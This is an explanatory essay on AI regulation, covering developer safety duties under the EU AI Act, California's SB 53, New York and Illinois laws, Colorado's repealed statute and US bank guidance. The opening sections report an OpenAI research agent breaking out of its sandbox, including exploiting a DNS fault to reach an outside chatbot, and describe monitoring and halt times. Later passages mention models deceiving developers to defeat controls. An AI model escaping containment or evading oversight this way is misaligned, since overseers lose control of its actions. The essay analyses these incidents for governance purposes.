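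A second, more limited escape happened on 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information. The agent exploited a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. During the pause it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

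In November, OpenAI explained its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, the document gives three reasons for controlling research more tightly than released products. Models in research haven't finished their safety training or reviews. Researchers sometimes run far larger set-ups than customers do, such as 10,000 agents working together on a famous fluid-flow problem. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one. OpenAI now trains these models without an internet connection and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That doesn't include the time people need to decide, and in September the halt came more than two hours after the human review began.

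These incidents are strong evidence that a model can cause harm before it has any application. The model that harmed Hugging Face had no customers and no intended purpose beyond research. The incidents are weaker evidence that a law is necessary, since OpenAI stopped voluntarily. But a company that pauses alone gives its rivals 11 days to catch up, and the next company may decide that this disadvantage is too great. A duty that applied to every large developer would reduce it.

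### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the AI company itself. They think frontier AI development is more like banking than drug manufacture, because developers keep changing their systems and a widely used system needs constant monitoring for new attacks. A drug company's later actions usually don't make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous, but a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail.

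Some of the dangers that process duties are meant to address come from people's actions rather than from the properties of any model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, a hostile employee might sabotage safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to restrain them. Other dangers come from combining models. A developer might own one model that works very independently but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker one that has such knowledge. Each could pass its own tests even though the two together could help someone make a weapon.

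Regulating the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their systems, so a duty to report on every new model is hard to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in its systems, and report separately when it makes a decision likely to create one.

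Their sample law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. A company with a budget of $1.6 billion might try to avoid the law by giving two subsidiaries $800 million each. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one. Such a split would also be easy to spot, because there are so few developers at the frontier.

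It is harder to address the risk that a small company may later build something dangerous for much less money. Spending is a sensible way to predict who will discover a new danger first, but a poor way to predict who will have the same dangerous capability three years later. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

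A law shouldn't wait until a company finds a dangerous capability before imposing duties on it, because the company would then have a reason not to look.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, separately from its list of high-risk uses. They must generally document their models, give technical information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

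The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its many business users. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

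The Act says little about how to do this. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, whose safety and security chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that follows it must:

- write a framework that defines levels of risk in advance and says which safeguards each level requires;
- examine at least four dangers, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
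- test the model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff;
- decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and hold the model back if it isn't;
- send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining that decision by the time it puts the model on the market.

A developer may skip independent evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

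Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A provider that refuses to sign still has the same duties. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to sign the Code or address the same matters in another way.

The rules are weakest on internal use. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, although signatories to the Code are expected to assess risks while developing models they intend to sell. OpenAI's July research model broke into another company's systems, but it probably fell outside the Act altogether because it was never meant for sale.

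### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After passing it, lawmakers rewrote it to resemble California's law.

| Law | Trigger for the full duties | Main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
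|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Training above 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
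| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, with revenue above $500 million | Register with the state; publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, puts similar duties on large developers from the start of 2027. Unlike the other two states' laws, it also requires an independent audit every year from 2028.

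The European and California penalties differ far more than the duties do. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Bad publicity may matter more to the company than the fine, but only if somebody notices the violation.

California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both SB 53 and the European rules, applies its risk process to models the company has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

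SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would clearly have had to report July's break-in if it had caused a death or injury. Without one, the most relevant provision covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The July models were being tested on hacking, not escape, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the provision applies. The developer makes the first judgment about whether it must report.

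### How well developers have complied

Developers began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine companies' policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards apply, and eleven address the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. METR's count does not show whether the companies followed their policies.

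In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Almost none of the companies had stated what level of capability would make them pause development.

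OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes fairly close to such a statement. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down, including a two-week pause in some training. A written threshold therefore seems to have influenced a costly decision, though the break-in alone might have had the same effect. The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of their internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing the decision.

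The Future of Life Institute assessed more than the frameworks. In December 2025 its panel of outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received some form of D. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and letter grades involve a lot of judgment, but SaferAI used a different method and reached a similarly poor opinion.

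Neither exercise directly measured whether companies keep their promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer in 2025 by checking 16 companies against their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could credit only what companies had disclosed. Companies may have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements, so some of the zeros probably reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Outsiders can't tell which ones, and that is a reason to give inspectors access.

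SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which turns some of their promises into legal duties. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI said it had complied with SB 53. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that this model hadn't shown that ability. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project couldn't bring a case itself.

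The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

According to Mätzler, it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. This is a quick start, and better than New York City's reliance on a helpline that misdirected callers.

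The office has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also depends on what companies choose to tell it. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

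### Thresholds that age

Critics of computing thresholds say that a fixed number soon picks out the wrong models. Developers can estimate the computing used in a language model's basic training as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text). The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

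6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 as the basis for R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model on tests of mathematics and programming.

R1 and o1 got much of their skill from reasoning training after pretraining and from extra computation while answering. Caputo (2025) argues that rules based on the scale of pretraining become less well founded as progress comes from other sources. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them crosses the threshold.

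It can be unclear which computing operations count toward California's threshold of 10^26. SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but doesn't mention generating artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for basic training, 1.5 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but without the artificial data it is 8.5 × 10^25, which is below it.

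A legislature can reply that most legal thresholds are rough and that a compute threshold only has to identify companies worth watching. The largest developers will cross it anyway. Adding a revenue test, as California does, spares small firms the full duties when computing becomes cheaper. But a revenue test can only narrow the group of developers covered, so it doesn't help with a dangerous model that is small and efficient enough to fall below the compute threshold. The European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold addresses that gap better, provided its staff notice the model in time.

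### Who decides what is safe enough

A more serious objection is that developers largely write the standards they must meet. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It also claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments. This is an advocacy group's judgment, but the legal point holds for California, where a company can satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing modest promises and keeping them. A company that promises more is more exposed to accusations of breaking its promises, and developers' lawyers will have learned from the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex to prefer flexible wording. The European rules are somewhat better, because the AI Office can reject a provider's view of what is acceptable.

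Developers also help shape the laws. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, Khan (2026) notes that the proposal appeared in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

Outside audits are the mildest remedy. Auditors could have read OpenAI's logs and asked why an internal software service offered a path to the internet. Qualified outsiders exist, since METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own reports on the July break-in. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its plan will pass a weak plan, much as a bank's validator can approve a model that serves the bank and harms applicants. Illinois's audits will be most useful if auditors can also say that a plan is inadequate, though auditors who depend on the developer for income may be slow to do so.

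Requiring approval before release would go further. Altman suggested in 2023 that a government agency license the most powerful models. ARI reports that the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified, so American developers face something like licensing without the safeguards of a licensing law. With a published standard, a company would at least know what it had to prove and have grounds for appeal. But licensing could delay models that help defenders find security flaws, and large companies can bear the delay more easily than small ones.

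A check at release comes too late for the danger that justifies this kind of rule. It wouldn't have applied to July's research model, which had no release date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, though it admits that matching their rigour will be difficult because new abilities bring unexpected behaviour. The requirement could become another form of paper compliance if developers alone judge the documents. A regulator that judged them would need enough staff who understand the training to avoid holding up every run.

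### Punishing misuse where it happens

The remaining objection is that the law should punish the person who does harm with a model rather than its developer, just as police don't usually charge a carmaker when a bank robber escapes in its car. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies under government supervision. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

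Punishment works best when there is a culprit who fears it. Nobody could be prosecuted for misuse in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's staff hadn't ordered the attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that training can also give a released model dangerous tendencies that its users have little ability to detect. If a model blackmails or defrauds its user, a rule about how people use it makes little sense. Someone willing to die in a biological attack won't worry about prison. Hugging Face could still sue, and the prospect of damages gives a developer good reason to take care, but no developer could pay for a disaster that killed a million people.

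They also dispute the idea that rules on use are less burdensome. They argue that under a 2025 Texas bill, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. That is a fair criticism of a badly drafted bill, but it doesn't show that every list of uses must be so broad. The European Commission's draft guidelines try to exclude some trivial tools.

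The objection is largely right about everyday harms. A model's developer doesn't know a lender's applicants and can't see which of them would have repaid. SB 53 deals with catastrophes, so even if the developer complied perfectly, a borrower whom a scoring model wrongly refused would still need protection from rules that bind the lender.

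## How each kind of rule is revised and how firmly it binds

Rules for lenders changed in both the European Union and the United States in 2026. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's main process duties and added two bans in the same law. American bank agencies replaced their process guidance easily, but largely because it doesn't bind anyone. These changes raise some doubt about the common argument from supporters of process-based rules that a duty to look for dangers stays useful as technology changes, while a list of uses goes out of date.

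### Who can change the AI Act's lists

Some parts of the AI Act are much easier to change than others.

| Part of the regime | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The bans | The European Parliament and the Council, by new legislation |
| The eight areas of high-risk use | The Parliament and the Council, by new legislation |
| The uses listed within each area | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
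| Official technical standards | The European standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| Guidelines on classification | The Commission |

The Commission changes the listed uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists eleven criteria that the Commission must consider before adding a use, including how much people depend on the system's result and how easy that result is to reverse. The Commission may remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

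The site gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest date Article 7 applies, because the article is in the part of the Act that legislators postponed in 2026. If that is right, they postponed both the duties that depend on the list and the quick way of updating it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must review the bans and the listed uses every year, but it has until August 2028 to review the eight areas. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission missed the first annual deadline, in August 2025. The Commission published its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) on 20 May 2026. Officials had examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had collected largely from news reports. The newest incident dated from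 May 2025, almost a year before the report was published.

About 30% of the incidents seemed relevant enough to the bans or the high-risk areas to deserve closer study. Many of these fell within one of the eight areas but didn't clearly match any listed use. Even so, the Commission proposed no change to the list. Most self-help chatbots that aren't medical devices fit none of the listed uses, and the Commission decided only to monitor them. It did the same with tenant screening and home insurance.

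Many of the national governments the Commission consulted thought it was too early to amend lists that nobody had yet enforced. That was a fair reason for caution, but it is also good evidence that lists go out of date, and that they can do so before they take effect. A general duty to look for foreseeable harm would already have applied to the maker of a self-help chatbot, without anyone having to classify the product.

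### Why the process duties had to wait

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards and other support were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027. The Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Their amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

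In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators blamed the delay on late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also names the standards as a cause. For example, an official standard could tell a lender how to measure the "appropriate" accuracy that the Act requires, and how many past loans to test. Without one, the lender must choose its own method and risk a fine if the authority later disagrees.

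But standards are voluntary under the Act, and a lender can show compliance in other ways. It also assesses its own scoring model, so it doesn't have to wait for an outside assessor. The legislators could therefore have let this duty begin on time. They decided the extra cost to firms wasn't justified, which is a reasonable concern, but the people these models score must wait another 16 months for protection.

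The delay may affect them for much longer than that, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt. The legislators clarified in 2026 that this exemption covers a whole type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. If a software firm lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can sell another thousand copies to private employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. Software changes often, so many products will eventually lose the exemption, but the firm has a reason to avoid a redesign that would make the tool safer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

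The Omnibus weakened some other duties permanently. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Small and medium-sized firms may also use simpler quality management systems. The Omnibus did not change the Annex III list.

### Two new bans within nine months

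The bans changed faster. In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had told a member of the Parliament that the Act's bans didn't cover sexual deepfakes. In its review, the Commission said that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation didn't fit, because the maker of such an image doesn't manipulate the victim into doing anything. The Parliament approved the Omnibus, including two new bans, on 16 June. The new bans took effect on 2 December, less than nine months after Bertuzzi's report.

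The ban on sexual images made without consent also covers video and audio, but only realistic depictions. It doesn't cover cartoons, or changes to an existing intimate picture that reveal nothing more, such as a new background. The ban on child sexual abuse material exempts people who have a right under national law to produce it, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking a system's safeguards.

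Supporters of application-based rules can fairly cite this as evidence that legislators can update a list quickly. But this update was easier because hardly anyone defends the banned uses, and because lawmakers could add the bans to the Omnibus, which was already under negotiation, instead of waiting for a separate proposal.

A general process duty might have made the provider of an ordinary image generator add safeguards earlier. It would have done less about an app built to undress people in photographs, because that app's provider wants the harmful result. A ban works better against that kind of provider.

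The bans also weaken the argument for delaying the high-risk duties. The maker of an ordinary image generator must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against producing this material, a requirement about as vague as the one for "appropriate" accuracy. The recitals advise comparing the safeguards with the state of the art, but legislators considered the harm urgent and imposed the duty, backed by the Act's highest fines, without waiting for a technical standard. Political urgency explains the different timetables at least as well as the difference between bans and process duties does.

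### A bank rule that isn't binding

American bank agencies can revise their guidance without legislation. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced the 2011 text with a letter signed by the director of its supervision division. For the 15 years the old text was in place, banks could apply it to new kinds of statistical model without an amendment, which is evidence that process rules can adapt. But the agencies excluded generative AI instead of relying on their general principles to cover it.

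Because the agencies have promised not to criticise a bank solely for departing from the new text, an examiner needs other grounds to act. If she finds that a large bank has never validated its scoring model, she has to show that its poor management of the model led to an unsafe practice or broke a law, perhaps because the bank lent billions on unchecked scores. This will usually be easier to show after the loans have gone bad, but validation is meant to find faults before then.

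The 2011 guidance wasn't formally binding either, but it had more force in practice. In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Federal Reserve had never sent the guidance. GAO concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that it was a rule, because it set expectations for banks and could lead them to change how they ran their core business.

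GAO's opinion gave Congress a chance to cancel the guidance but didn't make it enforceable law, since GAO accepted that it was non-binding. Brannon and Carey (2024), in *The Congressional Review Act*, explain that a GAO opinion can let Congress use that law's special procedures to overturn an agency's action even if the agency never submitted it to Congress. Congress first did this in 2018, to another agency's action, but did not overturn the bank guidance.

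GAO's reasoning fits the banks' complaint that examiners treated the old text as a set of fixed requirements. A bank that expects its examiner to object will change its behaviour even if no court could force it to. The agencies gave up much of that informal power by promising not to criticise banks for departing from the new text.

Regulators can still put pressure on banks by asking questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. According to its unnamed sources, the regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, used agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions cover technology that the agencies had excluded from their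 guidance six months earlier. The OCC followed in November with its framework for examiners.

Supervision has a clear advantage over legislation because an examiner can ask about a new danger the week she hears of it. A bank that has no answer will probably start looking for one. But the public can't see the questions, the answers or the standard she judges them by, so outsiders can't tell whether she has asked enough or treated two banks alike.

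### Colorado replaces its duties before they begin

Colorado tried to put process duties for AI into a state statute. The law its governor signed in May 2024 applied to AI systems used for consequential decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. Like the AI Act's rules for listed uses, it imposed process duties based on how a system was used. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes a duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers, along with annual impact assessments. Deployers would also have needed risk management programmes, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

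None of these duties took effect. Colorado first postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts, while industry criticised the law and opponents challenged it in federal court. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the replacement too.

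Colorado's new law drops the most demanding process duties, which were the duty of care and the annual assessments. It still requires notifying people, documenting systems, keeping records and providing human review. Its trigger is still based on use, as the law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains that the state's attorney general must write rules on the required disclosures by the date the law takes effect. New York City's experience suggests that the definition of material influence will matter a great deal, because an employer that can describe its software as a minor factor may escape even these lighter duties.

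### Penalties and who can impose them

Europe has the highest maximum penalties. *EU AI Act penalties enforcement* lists three levels of fine, each with a fixed amount and a share of worldwide turnover. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: bans | €35 million or 7% of turnover | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
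| AI Act: high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The same, once the duties begin |
| AI Act: misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | The same |
| US bank guidance | None for departing from the guidance itself | Federal bank supervisors, if the bank broke a law or acted unsafely |
| Colorado's new law | $20,000 per violation | The state attorney general only |

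For a bank with €3 billion in turnover, the AI Act's maximum fine is €210 million for a banned practice and €90 million for breaching a high-risk duty. Colorado's figure is much smaller, but if each person who didn't receive a required notice counted as a separate violation, 5,000 missing notices could cost $100 million.

Federal banking law lets American bank supervisors order a bank to correct an unsafe practice, and it also lets them fine the bank. The maximum fine for the worst deliberate misconduct is $1 million a day or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever is less, before adjustment for inflation. These powers don't depend on SR 26-2, so the agencies kept them when they weakened the guidance.

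The Omnibus strengthened enforcement in one respect by putting the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can enter business premises and copy records. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of refusal. The office doesn't supervise a bank's own scoring model, which the national financial supervisor normally oversees.

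A high maximum penalty deters a firm only if an authority is likely to impose it. A large American bank has examiners watching it all year, so it may take an informal warning more seriously than a small software company takes a possible fine of €15 million from an authority it has never dealt with. The authority's priorities matter especially because none of these rules gives a rejected applicant her own claim for damages. European consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, but Colorado's new law will have little effect if the attorney general has other priorities.

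### What flexibility gains and gives away

Flexible rules make mistakes easier to correct. Bank agencies could issue a letter to relieve small banks of unnecessary reviews, while the European Union needed an amending law to narrow the AI Act's definition of a safety component, almost two years after the Act took effect. A flexible duty also covers products that nobody thought to list.

But an agency that can improve its guidance by letter can also weaken it that way. The American agencies cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as their reasons for the 2026 revision, and didn't mention borrowers. Later officials could restore the old expectations just as easily, but a bank that had cut its validation team in a month might need years to hire and train another. If the guidance changes often, banks may also wait for the next letter instead of investing in the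 work.

Statutes offer less protection against this than they seem to. Before any firm had to comply, legislators in the EU and Colorado postponed burdensome process duties, and Colorado then repealed most of its own. The votes were public, so citizens at least know who was responsible. But firms can estimate what a future duty will cost them and lobby against it, while an applicant wrongly refused without that duty in place does not know she has lost anything. Victims of nudification apps knew what had happened to them, which helps explain why their protection came first.
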